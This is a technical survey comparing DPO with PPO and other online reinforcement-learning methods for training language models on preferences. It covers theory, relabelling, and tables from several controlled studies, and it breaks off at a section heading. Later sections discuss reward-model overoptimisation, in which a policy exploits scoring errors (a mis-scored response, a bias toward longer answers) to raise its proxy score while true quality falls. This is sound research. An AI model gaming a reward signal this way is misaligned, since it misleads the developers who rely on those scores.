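DPO needs more coverage than online reinforcement learning. For data sampled from the reference model, Song and colleagues measure coverage by the largest value that the ratio π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) can take. DPO needs a limit on this ratio for every possible policy, so the reference model must give every response some minimum probability. In the four-response example the limit is 10, because D has a reference probability of 0.1. For a 100-token response whose tokens each have probability one half, it is about 10³⁰. Online reinforcement learning needs the limit only for policies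 near the reference model, because the penalty keeps the policy there. In the example, π∗ has a KL divergence of 0.54 from the reference model, and no policy within that distance can give a response more than about 5 times its reference probability.

A small KL divergence from the reference model does not rule out large differences in the probability of individual responses. A policy can write a response 1% of the time that the reference model would write e⁵⁴ times less often, and the KL divergence can still be only 0.53. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that such ratios stay reasonably small for policies near the reference model. In their experiments, adding a KL penalty on freshly sampled responses improved DPO, but Swamy and colleagues point out that it has not fully closed the gap with online methods.

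### A disputed condition on the reference model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the two methods optimise the same objective if and only if every pair satisfies

log π₀(y_c | x) − log π₀(y_r | x) > −[r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)]/β.

π∗ gives the chosen response more probability than the rejected one if and only if the reward gap, divided by β, exceeds the reference model's log-odds in favour of the rejected response. The proof starts from the formula for π∗, in which the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one equal the reference model's log-odds plus the gap divided by β. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO's derivation assumes the reward gap is always large enough.

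The derivation doesn't need that assumption, as the pair A and B shows at β = 10. The reference model's log-odds of B over A are −0.29, and the reward gap adds only 0.1, so the condition fails. The optimal policy has odds of B to A of 0.83, so it writes A more often, although B is better. DPO with a soft label stops at a margin of 1, where the log-odds have risen by 0.1, which gives the same odds of 0.83. Both methods therefore produce the same policy, and it ranks the pair in the wrong order. DPO puts the change from the reference model into the Bradley-Terry formula, and that change is positive whenever the reward gap is.

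Even when the condition holds, the two optima differ with hard labels, because hard labels give the DPO margin no finite target. The condition is also not necessary for the optima to coincide.

Yang and colleagues are right that, in practice, a DPO run can lower its loss and still leave the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. The push on the pair also weakens as training proceeds. In the example at β = 10, its strength falls from 0.5 to 0.05 by the time B becomes as likely as A. But PPO can also leave the pair in the wrong order, and at this β its optimum does. The condition is more useful as a warning about a large β and a poor reference model than as a way to distinguish the methods. The paper's remedy adds a constraint that favours the preferred response, which may be what a developer wants, but it changes the objective that PPO and DPO share.

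### When a network can't represent the target

Developers often restrict the policy during fine-tuning, for example by freezing some of its layers. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can make the two methods produce different models, even with unlimited data and exact preference probabilities.

In a version of their example, two good responses have a reward of 1 and a bad one has a reward of 0. The reference model produces each response a third of the time. The policy has only one adjustable parameter, t, and its probabilities are proportional to exp(t) for one good response, exp(−t) for the other and 1 for the bad response. The policy can therefore make the bad response rarer only by favouring one good response over the other.

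DPO leaves t at zero because the comparisons conflict. Ranking the first good response above the bad one requires a positive t, ranking the second above it requires a negative t, and the two good responses should tie. The resulting uniform policy scores 0.67 on the shared objective at β = 0.1. The best policy for that objective produces one of the good responses nearly all the time and scores 0.89. It gets the comparison between the good responses badly wrong, but PPO penalizes this only through the KL term, since both responses have the same reward.

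Relabelling doesn't remove this difference, because DPO in the example already has perfect soft labels. New samples don't always remove it either. Shi and colleagues prove that an online version of DPO, even with specially designed sampling, can produce a policy no better than ordinary DPO's.

The opposite problem arises when the reward model can't represent people's true preferences. DPO can then still find the right policy if it has enough human labels, while PPO inherits the reward model's errors. DPO loses this advantage if the developer relabels the data with the reward model. The middle column below follows the analysis by Shi and colleagues, and the last column applies the same reasoning to data with soft labels from the reward model.

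| Limitation | PPO against DPO on human labels | PPO against DPO on the reward model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | equal | equal |
| Policy can't represent the optimum | PPO at least as good | PPO at least as good |
| Reward model can't represent the true reward | DPO at least as good | equal, with the same errors, if the policy can represent the reward model's optimum |
| Both | either can win | either can win on true quality; PPO at least as good on the reward model's objective |

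To test the theory, Shi and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter policy, using a public harmlessness model as the ground truth for preferences. When they froze half of the policy's layers and kept the reward model perfect, reinforcement learning beat online DPO. When they limited the reward model instead, online DPO won. In their set-up, online DPO learns from the true preferences, so the second result doesn't apply to a developer whose labels come from the weak reward model.

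Training in practice also stops before either method reaches its optimum, so the scale of the rewards matters. A reward gap of 3 corresponds to a soft label of 0.953, and a gap of 5 to 0.993. These labels produce nearly the same DPO loss, but at β = 1 the optimal odds they imply differ by a factor of about 7. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO with suitable sampling follows nearly the same gradient as the shared objective once its implicit rewards are close to the true ones, but the approximation can break down when rewards are large. In their experiments, raising the reward scale from 0.4 to 4 gave reinforcement learning a clear lead over online DPO.

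### Explicit and implicit rewards

A separate reward model scores a finished response. DPO's implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios, one for each token, so the policy must also implicitly assign a value to every unfinished response, based on what may follow it. Suppose responses A and D begin with the same word, and B and C begin with another. A reward model only has to learn the four scores. The policy also has to learn how often to write each opening word, which depends on the rewards of both continuations and on how likely the reference model is to write them. At the optimum, the two words have almost equal probabilities, 0.51 and 0.49, although one of them begins both the best response and the worst.

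DPO can need more labelled data than a reward model to reach the same accuracy. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n labelled pairs, the reward model's squared error shrinks in proportion to (k log d)/n, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d/n. If ten features out of a thousand matter, these rates are about 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants. The result relies on an estimator designed to find a small number of features, and the proof doesn't extend directly to longer responses.

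Swamy and colleagues measured the difference by training three kinds of reward model from the same Pythia checkpoint on the same human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The first was an ordinary reward model. The second added up the policy's token log-probabilities, and the third, DPO's implicit reward, also subtracted the reference model's. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell from the first to the second and again from the second to the third. In best-of-N selection, the more accurate kinds also picked better summaries as the number of candidates grew.

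One proposed explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. This is supported by the finding that reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as larger ones did. If so, training a reward model finds a fairly simple rule that fits the preferences, and optimising against it limits the search to policies that are optimal for simple rules. DPO on the original labels searches among all policies, so it needs more data to find a good one.

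If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is no easier than writing. It did in two tests. With two-word summaries, a further round of training on reward-model labels improved the DPO policy's win rate by about one percentage point at most. With a reward that counted words matching a human-written summary, the extra round brought no improvement. Coverage alone could explain the first result, because there are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers the good ones more easily. The second result is hard to explain that way.

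### What is left after relabelling

If the benefit comes from training a separate reward model, relabelling should give DPO much of it. Experiments by Swamy and colleagues support this, even though their paper's title refers to the value of reinforcement learning. To keep the optimiser the same, they trained every policy with DPO rather than PPO, and their "online" policies learned from new samples that a reward model had labelled. For each prompt, they drew 25 responses and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. This beat DPO on the original labels, with the same starting model and number of updates. The paper is good evidence for labelling new samples with a reward model, but it can't show that PPO would do better.

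The main argument for expecting no difference between PPO and DPO on relabelled data is that both start with the same information. A frozen reward model contains no information about human preferences beyond its training data, and sampling from the policy adds no human judgements. With unlimited computing power, a developer could work out the optimal policy from the reward model without sampling from the policy.

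The two methods don't necessarily use the same amount of the reward model's information. One hard label for A and B records only that B scores higher. Soft labels on three well-chosen pairs are enough to recover π∗ in the four-response example, but no dataset can cover all possible responses to a real prompt. DPO has to generalise from the responses in its dataset to everything else the policy might write through the implicit reward, which was the least accurate of the three kinds. PPO can use the reward model to score each new response, but this is an advantage only where the score is accurate.

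A narrower experiment by Swamy and colleagues helps to separate the effect of the labels from that of the responses. GPT-4o labelled pairs of responses sampled from the supervised fine-tuned model, and the researchers trained both a DPO policy and a reward model on them. Training on new samples from the same fine-tuned model, labelled by the reward model, produced a policy about as good as the first. Training on samples from the DPO policy, labelled by the same reward model, improved the policy further. In another experiment, nearly tripling the number of prompts for the new samples barely raised the win rate. The improvement therefore came mainly from drawing responses from a better policy, rather than from new labels or more prompts.

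### The loss or the source of the responses

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, varied the loss and the source of the responses but used one reward model, ArmoRM, throughout. It labelled responses from other models for offline training and responses from the policy itself, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, for online training. The prompts and the number of examples were the same. The losses were DPO, GRPO and KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad. With each loss, the win rate was 1.3 to 1.6 times as high after online training as after offline training.

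The loss made less difference than this when the data stayed fixed. GRPO uses PPO's clipped objective, but on static data it fell well short of its online version, as DPO did. *Humanline* also cites a 2024 finding, by Kawin Ethayarajh and others, that PPO on static data with a fixed reference model performs about as well as offline DPO. Both results suggest that the clipped objective alone doesn't give PPO an advantage over DPO, and that most of the advantage comes from online training.

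Besides using fresh responses, online training as *Humanline* describes it updates the reference model to match the changing policy, while the offline runs kept theirs fixed. *Humanline* then tested two changes to the offline runs. At every step, the code copied the policy's previous weights into the reference model, and it limited each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss. With both changes, all three losses did about as well on the old responses as in online training. Copying the weights accounted for most of the improvement but wasn't enough alone.

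A moving reference model weakens the KL penalty, so some of the apparent advantage of fresh responses may come from the weaker penalty. The paper's own explanation draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities. It proposes that online sampling and clipping both bring training closer to human perception. But it assumes, without testing, that people misjudge a language model's outputs the same way they misjudge monetary gambles, so the training results are better supported than the explanation.

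The two changes also didn't make every static dataset good enough. *Humanline* divided the old responses into quarters by how likely the starting model was to write them. Training on the least likely quarter, where the average token probability was below about 0.7, gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. A developer relabelling old responses can compute this probability before training and replace the responses that the starting model would rarely write.

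## What controlled comparisons have measured

An experiment to test whether PPO or DPO makes better use of a reward model should vary only the method. Both runs should start from the same model, use the same prompts and learn from the same frozen reward model. Researchers should put about equal effort into tuning each method. A gold judge that supplied none of the training labels should then grade the results.

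Breaking one of these conditions can shift the result as much as the choice of method does. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* reports that on SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, DPO produced safe responses 55% of the time when it started from a general supervised fine-tuned model, and 72% when that model was first trained on the dataset's safe responses. If the model that labelled the data also grades the policies, the experiment measures how well each method raises the score that model gives, and a policy can score well by exploiting that model's mistakes.

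Comparisons can easily overlook how far each policy has moved from the reference model. With hard labels, β no longer determines how far DPO moves the policy, so using the same β doesn't make two runs comparable. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) plotted quality against KL divergence for many checkpoints, so readers can compare policies that have moved equally far.

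None of the six studies here meets every condition. The two most recent are the one by Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA and *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025). The other four date from 2024 and include studies by Tang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Ivison and colleagues. The fourth is *HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, also at NVIDIA.

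| Study | Who labelled DPO's pairs | Source of the responses | Online algorithm | Who graded the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | a 340B reward model | the starting model | RLOO and an online KL loss | the same 340B reward model |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | an 8B reward model, or an answer checker | the starting model, or the policy during training | GRPO | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, or the answer checker |
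| Tang and colleagues | an 11B preference model | the original dataset | IPO on fresh samples | the same 11B preference model |
| Xu and colleagues | the original annotators, a reward model or test cases | the original dataset, or the policy in rounds | PPO | separate reward models, GPT-4 or test cases |
| Ivison and colleagues | the original annotators | the original dataset | PPO | 11 benchmarks |
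| Wang and colleagues | human annotators | the original dataset | PPO and REINFORCE | benchmarks |

Only Xu's team and Khaki and colleagues compared PPO itself with DPO on a reward model's labels. Khaki's comparison was smaller and used a memory-limited PPO run. The 2025 studies used methods related to PPO that have no value model, so their results are useful for judging the effect of sampling fresh responses but much less useful for judging PPO's other parts.

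### One judge for the labels and the results

Sun and colleagues treated the scores from NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth for response quality. The reward model labelled the DPO training data, which consisted of responses sampled from 120,000 prompts. It also scored responses during the online runs and graded every finished policy. The starting models were 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, fine-tuned on responses from a larger NVIDIA model.

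The online runs applied two of the reward-aware losses described earlier to four new responses per prompt. The KL loss works online without modification. The squared loss has the same gradient as RLOO when each response's value is compared with the average of the other three. Both losses also work on a fixed dataset, so the researchers could move from offline to online training without changing the loss.

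The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won against its starting model. The chat prompts resemble the training prompts, while the AlpacaEval prompts come from a different source. Each 8B figure is the average of three runs, and each 70B figure comes from a single run.

| Training | Source of rewards or labels | 8B, chat | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, chat | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
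| DPO, offline | judge | 70.5 | 71.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| KL loss, offline | judge | 70.2 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Squared loss, offline | judge | 60.1 | 63.8 | 76.1 | 73.4 |
| KL loss, online | judge | 78.6 | 77.9 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Squared loss, online (RLOO) | judge | 77.9 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 76.1 |
| KL loss, online | learned model | 57.3 | 58.5 | 52.9 | 52.2 |
| Squared loss, online (RLOO) | learned model | 57.3 | 56.7 | 52.6 | 53.8 |

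With the judge's own scores, online training beat offline training for both losses at both sizes. The online 70B runs did so after only 250 steps of 64 prompts, about 13% of the set, whereas the offline runs made a full pass.

Comparisons of DPO with RLOO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, gave mixed results. RLOO beat DPO by 7.4 points on chat prompts with the 8B model but lost by 3.2 points with the 70B model, and by 6.1 points on AlpacaEval. Several RLOO runs crashed partway through training, so the 70B result may reflect instability more than the performance RLOO can reach when training succeeds. Still, a developer can't assume that an online algorithm such as RLOO will beat DPO.

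The last two rows cover the more common situation, in which the true judge is a group of people and the developer has only a model of their preferences. The researchers trained such a model on the judge's preference labels, starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy, and repeated the online runs with it. The 70B policies barely improved on the starting model, even though the researchers favoured them by picking the checkpoint that the true judge scored highest on validation prompts.

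Offline DPO looks far better here, at 70.5% against 57.3% for the 8B model, but the methods no longer share a reward model. DPO used the judge's labels, while the online methods used a model trained to imitate the judge. No run trained DPO on labels from that learned model. If the learned model agrees with most of the labels it was trained on, using it to relabel the same pairs would change few labels, and DPO would probably stay ahead. If it labelled newly sampled pairs instead, DPO would have less protection from its mistakes.

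Sun's team also repeated the whole procedure. In each new round, the latest policy became both the starting point and the reference model, and the offline runs got new samples from it. These are the win rates on chat prompts:

| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, offline DPO | 68.0 | 76.1 | 83.0 |
| 70B, offline KL loss | 75.9 | 85.2 | 90.3 |
| 70B, online KL loss | 85.7 | 88.3 | 90.1 |

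The online lead of almost ten points disappeared by the third round, though online training was still 1.6 points ahead on AlpacaEval. Two rounds of offline DPO brought the 8B model close to the result of one online round. Each round also used new prompts and a new reference model, so the improvement can't be credited to the new responses alone. The first DPO round scored 68.0% here and 70.5% in the main comparison, which gives some idea of how much runs of the same recipe vary.

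### Training DPO on responses from a changing policy

Lanchantin and colleagues treated the difference between offline and online training as a matter of degree. In their set-up, one copy of the model generates responses while another trains, and the code copies the new weights to the generator every s updates. Training is online when this happens after every update (s = 1), offline when the generator keeps its starting weights throughout, and semi-online in between.

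All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The version of GRPO used subtracts the group's average score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It makes only one update per batch of responses, so PPO's clipping never takes effect. The comparison is therefore between the DPO loss and a simple policy-gradient method without PPO's other components.

#### Mathematics with checkable answers

For mathematics, a program checked each answer. DPO trained on one correct and one incorrect response per prompt, and GRPO used the result of that check as its reward. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over 50 attempts.

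| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

On Math500, offline DPO gained a little over half as much as online DPO. Letting the generator lag by up to 100 updates did not measurably hurt performance, so the responses don't have to come from the latest version of the model. Online DPO and GRPO differed by less than a point on all three tests, and AMC23 is too noisy to rank the methods that used updated responses.

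These results show that the DPO loss can learn from correct and incorrect answers about as well as GRPO does when both get fresh responses. They don't cover the main risk of online preference training, because a checker doesn't make the kinds of mistakes that a learned reward model makes.

#### Open-ended instructions with a learned reward model

The second set of runs is closer to the choice a developer faces. The team took 1,000 prompts people had sent to ChatGPT and scored responses to them with Athene-RM-8B, a public reward model. GRPO used the scores directly, while DPO trained on pairs made of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. Other language models, which had supplied no labels, judged the results on the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks.

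| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 updates | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Training on responses from the current model rather than an earlier one made a large difference in these experiments. With the same reward model and prompts, online DPO beat offline DPO by 30 points on AlpacaEval and 12 on Arena-Hard. GRPO also beat offline DPO by a wide margin. That comparison is the closest these experiments come to testing reinforcement learning against a dataset relabelled only once. Online DPO led GRPO in three of the four combinations of benchmark and judge and trailed it by about four points in the fourth.

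The AlpacaEval gain may overstate how much the responses improved. Responses grew longer during the online and semi-online runs because Athene-RM-8B tends to score longer responses higher. The researchers adjusted for length when they chose checkpoints, and the AlpacaEval score also corrects for it, but neither correction guarantees that the extra text was useful.

Training only on chat prompts also made the model worse at mathematics, which the chat benchmarks don't measure. Online DPO with the reward model lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0% and on AMC23 from 23.7% to 15.0%. Adding mathematics prompts, rewarded by the answer checker, prevented this. The mixed run reached 57.3% on Math500 and did slightly better on chat than the chat-only run. The paper gives no mathematics scores for offline DPO or GRPO after chat training, so it is unclear from these results whether the loss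 comes from online training, the reward model or the narrow choice of prompts.

### PPO against DPO on the original labels

In one of the most widely cited comparisons of PPO and DPO, Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with each method on five preference datasets in 2024. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs and tuned the settings for both methods on two of the datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average across 11 benchmarks, a difference they report as statistically significant.

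The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's.

| Dataset | All benchmarks | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | +0.6 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena | +1.2 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF | +0.1 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | +0.3 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 |
| Average | +0.7 | +2.9 | +2.3 | −2.5 |

PPO's average advantage on safety comes from Chatbot Arena; on the other four datasets, DPO was ahead by 0.2 points on average. Chatbot Arena's voters often prefer responses that would score poorly on a safety test, and training on their votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. DPO also lowered the coding score, from 45.1 to 42.4 on StackExchange and 39.0 on Nectar, while PPO raised it on every dataset, to between 45.6 and 47.7.

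Much of PPO's lead thus comes from avoiding damage to the model's existing skills. PPO may have avoided this damage because its runs stayed closer to the starting model, which a comparison at equal KL divergence would have tested. This could also explain why PPO trailed DPO on truthfulness, the skill that preference training improved most, since a policy that moves less also gains less. PPO's 1.3-point lead on reasoning may have another cause. The PPO-trained models were far more likely to write out their reasoning step by step, even when the prompt contained no example of it.

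The same paper has a confusing passage about its later runs on Llama 3. The text says that the trends matched the earlier experiments and gives "DPO performing better than PPO" as one of them. The earlier experiments had found the opposite, and so did the Llama 3 runs themselves:

| Llama 3, 8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 61.3 |
| DPO | 64.1 |
| PPO, 8B reward model | 64.9 |
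| PPO, 70B reward model | 65.8 |
| PPO, 70B reward model, extra mathematics and code prompts | 58.9 |

The sentence almost certainly swaps the two names. The first PPO run is the fairest comparison with DPO because its reward model was the same size as the policy, and its lead of 0.8 points is close to the average on Llama 2. Using the 70B reward model doubled that lead, but DPO was not given the larger model's labels. With the extra prompts, PPO did worse than no preference training at all, mostly because its reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. The team had reused its Llama 2 settings, so the drop may be due to tuning as much as to the prompts.

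These runs did not test relabelling, because only PPO used a reward model. PPO's small advantage may come from that model, from training on fresh responses, or from both.

Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with several algorithms. PPO and REINFORCE used the same reward model, while DPO trained directly on only 6,766 human-labelled pairs. The REINFORCE policy scored 85.0 on Arena-Hard, the highest score at the start of October 2024, which is good evidence for that reward model and for online training with it. But the reward model was trained to predict separate ratings of each response's helpfulness before it was trained on the pairs, so it had information that a binary preference label leaves out. The study also doesn't show how DPO would have performed with that model's labels.

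### PPO against DPO on relabelled samples

Xu and colleagues trained DPO on the original labels and also trained an iterative version, a comparison missing from the other 2024 studies. In each round of the iterative version, the policy writes new responses, a learned reward model labels them, and the latest policy becomes the reference model for the next round. They tested this version on dialogue, safety and code.

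On HH-RLHF, the dialogue task, the gold judge scored DPO on the original labels at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. Training on relabelled samples thus closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO. When GPT-4 compared responses directly, PPO won 36% of comparisons with iterative DPO, lost 28% and tied the rest. Against ordinary DPO, PPO won 42% and lost 30%.

The safety results are harder to interpret. In this experiment, the response labelled as preferred was the safer one, or the more helpful one if both were safe. All the policies below started from the model that had already been trained on safe responses. Helpfulness is scored relative to a published model, and the evaluation models were not used in training.

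| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, original labels | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| DPO, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| DPO, without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | 4.47 | 99.6% |

Iterative DPO became as safe as PPO but much less helpful. The labelling rule doesn't easily explain the lower helpfulness. By the second round 99.7% of the policy's responses were safe, so from then on most labels should have depended on helpfulness, yet helpfulness hardly changed. Filtering the original pairs also had a large effect, so the comparison with PPO depends heavily on which DPO baseline is used. The paper's summary table uses the third-row version, the least helpful of the three trained on original labels.

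For code, test cases supplied both PPO's reward and the labels for iterative DPO, so neither method had to cope with an inaccurate reward model. These are the percentages of introductory APPS problems solved within five attempts:

| Model size | Before | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 13B | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 34B | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |

Iterative DPO made models of every size worse, while PPO improved the two larger ones. On CodeContest, the 34B model's score rose from 15.2% to 22.4% with PPO and fell to 3.2% with iterative DPO. Training with DPO on the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs produced a model that solved no problems and wrote a lot of meaningless code.

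In the 2025 results on mathematics, DPO matched GRPO with labels from an equally strict checker. This casts doubt on what seemed in 2024 to be strong evidence that the DPO loss couldn't handle hard tasks, even with nearly perfect labels. The two studies built their pairs differently. When none of the five sampled programs was correct, Xu's team used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response, which the policy might never write. Lanchantin's team skipped prompts that had no correct sample. They also found DPO prone to sudden collapse and fixed much of this by raising a stabilising constant in the optimiser. The tasks and models differ too, so no one has shown which change made DPO work.

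### What fresh responses contribute

Tang and colleagues designed their 2024 experiments to find out why online training does better than offline training. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on each of four human datasets, used it to relabel all the pairs, and treated its preferences as the truth. They trained the offline policies directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policies, they trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to label pairs of new responses as the policy generated them. In the main comparison, the policies and smaller preference models had 770 million parameters, and both kinds of training used the IPO loss.

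The design gave offline training two advantages. The labels for offline training came directly from the judge, while the online runs relied on an imperfect copy of the judge. The team also tried various learning rates, penalty strengths and run lengths for offline training, but only one configuration for online training. Online training still reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and generally did better at the same KL divergence. The difference was largest on summarisation and helpfulness.

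Online training uses many more responses, so better coverage of the possible responses could explain its advantage. To test this, the researchers saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run because the policy starts from the same weights and receives the same updates. Randomly shuffling them keeps the data the same, but most pairs no longer match what the policy would write at that point in training. Shuffling removed most of the advantage on three of the datasets, but on Chatbot Arena the shuffled run came close to the online one. A small amount of shuffling did not reduce performance, which agrees with the later finding that a generator can lag by several updates without harm.

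Training on better responses didn't help much either. The team sampled pairs of responses from the finished online policies, had the judge label them, and trained the starting policy on them offline. The resulting policy was only slightly better than the starting policy and far worse than the policies that had generated its training data. Data close to what the starting policy would generate did help. A developer who relabels responses from a much stronger model should therefore not expect the policy to catch up with that model.

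The 2025 studies measured the gain from fresh responses with the loss and the reward model held fixed. The gain was about 8.5 points on chat prompts for the KL loss at both of Sun's model sizes, 5 points on Math500 for DPO, and 30 points on AlpacaEval. These figures may overstate the effect of fresh responses alone. In Lanchantin's experiments, the reference model sometimes moved along with the generator, and on mathematics online DPO's responses collapsed in length when the reference model stayed fixed. In the *Humanline* experiments described earlier, a moving reference model could recover much of the online advantage without any new responses.

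### What the loss contributes

Once both methods train on fresh responses, the choice of loss matters less, though its effect isn't always small. Online DPO and GRPO scored within a point of each other on mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every correct response with every incorrect one, and adding the GRPO loss to DPO's, but neither made a substantial difference. Tang's team found that the gap between online and offline training remained when they switched to a loss that doesn't contrast two responses.

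The exception is Sun and colleagues' 70B model, for which the online KL loss beat RLOO by 7 points on chat prompts and 9 on AlpacaEval. The four-response example suggests why. Suppose the first batch contains each response once, with β = 1. RLOO weights the updates for A, B, C and D by −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2, while the KL loss weights them by −0.22, −0.16, −0.01 and 0.39. If the reward model mistakenly scores D at 20 instead of 3, D's weight rises to 19 under RLOO but only to 0.75 under the KL loss. The KL loss thus limits the harm from extreme scores online as it does offline. In the experiments, it also raised reward faster than RLOO with slower growth in KL divergence, and none of its runs crashed.

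None of this isolates what PPO's value model and clipped updates add. Of these studies, the one by Xu's team comes closest, using learned rewards and relabelled samples. On dialogue, PPO scored 0.04 higher than iterative DPO on the judge's scale. On SafeRLHF, it was about as safe but far more helpful. Both results combine the effects of the loss, PPO's fresher responses (iterative DPO gets a new batch only once per round), and the team's careful tuning of PPO.

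### What the reward model contributes

The reward model had the largest single effect in these studies. Replacing the judge with a learned copy lowered scores under the online KL loss by 21 points for Sun's 8B policy and 33 points for the 70B one, several times the drop from moving from online to offline training.

Tang's online runs also relied on a learned copy of the judge, yet they still beat offline training on the judge's own labels. The two papers' results therefore conflict on whether an imperfect reward model cancels the benefit of online training. Different starting models may explain some of the conflict. Tang's had learned to imitate all the responses in the preference data, good and bad, so even a mediocre reward model had plenty of room to improve them. Sun's had learned from the responses of a much larger model, so the remaining differences in quality were probably harder to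 judge. Tang's preference models also took both responses as input together, and they had a smaller judge to imitate, with 11 billion parameters instead of 340 billion.

Neither team trained DPO on labels from the learned copy, so their results can't separate the harm a weak reward model does to any method from the extra harm it does when a policy optimises against it online.

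## How each method fails and how the failure shows

A flawed reward model can harm both methods, but at different points. In PPO, the harm starts when the policy generates a response that the reward model scores too highly, because the update then makes similar responses more common. DPO on relabelled pairs can only learn mistakes already in the labels, but training does not score the responses the policy would generate outside those pairs.

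### When the score rises and quality falls

The five-response version of the example gave E a reference probability of 0.0001 and a reward of 10. Suppose the 10 is a mistake and E is really as bad as A, with a true reward of 0. At β = 1, the optimal policy for the reward model's scores produces E 32% of the time. Its average score is 4.6, up from 2.08 for the optimum without E, but its average true reward drops to 1.42. This overoptimisation occurs even in the exact solution of the shared objective, so a better optimiser would only reach it sooner.

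Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect under PPO without paying people to judge every checkpoint. A 6-billion-parameter reward model acted as the gold judge and labelled 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and ran PPO against them with no KL penalty. The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, and it closely followed

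gold score = d(a − b log d), with d = √KL,

where the starting policy scores zero and a and b are constants fitted to the runs. The same a worked for reward models of every size, so b alone captured the benefit of a larger one.

This curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak. A policy that stops at twice the peak's KL divergence keeps 92% of the best possible gain. A developer therefore doesn't have to stop exactly at the peak, but a long run without an independent judge can lose everything training gained.

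For quality to fall, some errors must be larger where the score is high, as with response E. Independent random noise wouldn't cause the fall. If a score is the true quality plus such noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, quality rises by half a point on average for each extra point of score.

The KL penalty helped less than its place in the objective suggests. In these runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, but it fits the dialogue runs of Xu and colleagues, where removing the penalty did little harm once they had picked the best checkpoint. A larger reward model and more preference data did raise the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, reward models of every size did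 little better than chance.

KL divergence is also a poor basis for comparing methods. Picking the best of 60,000 responses moves a policy by only 10 units of KL divergence, and PPO needed a much larger KL divergence to reach the same gold score as best-of-N selection. Comparing PPO and DPO at equal KL divergence has the same weakness, although it is still more informative than comparing them at equal β.

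*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies the same problem with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Its law also accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the reward model, and it fits the results with an R² of 97% to 99%. The paper tests the law on best-of-N selection and on policy tilting, which reweights a policy's responses by their scores, so the results provide little evidence of how PPO or DPO behaves during training.

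### What a frozen dataset can prevent

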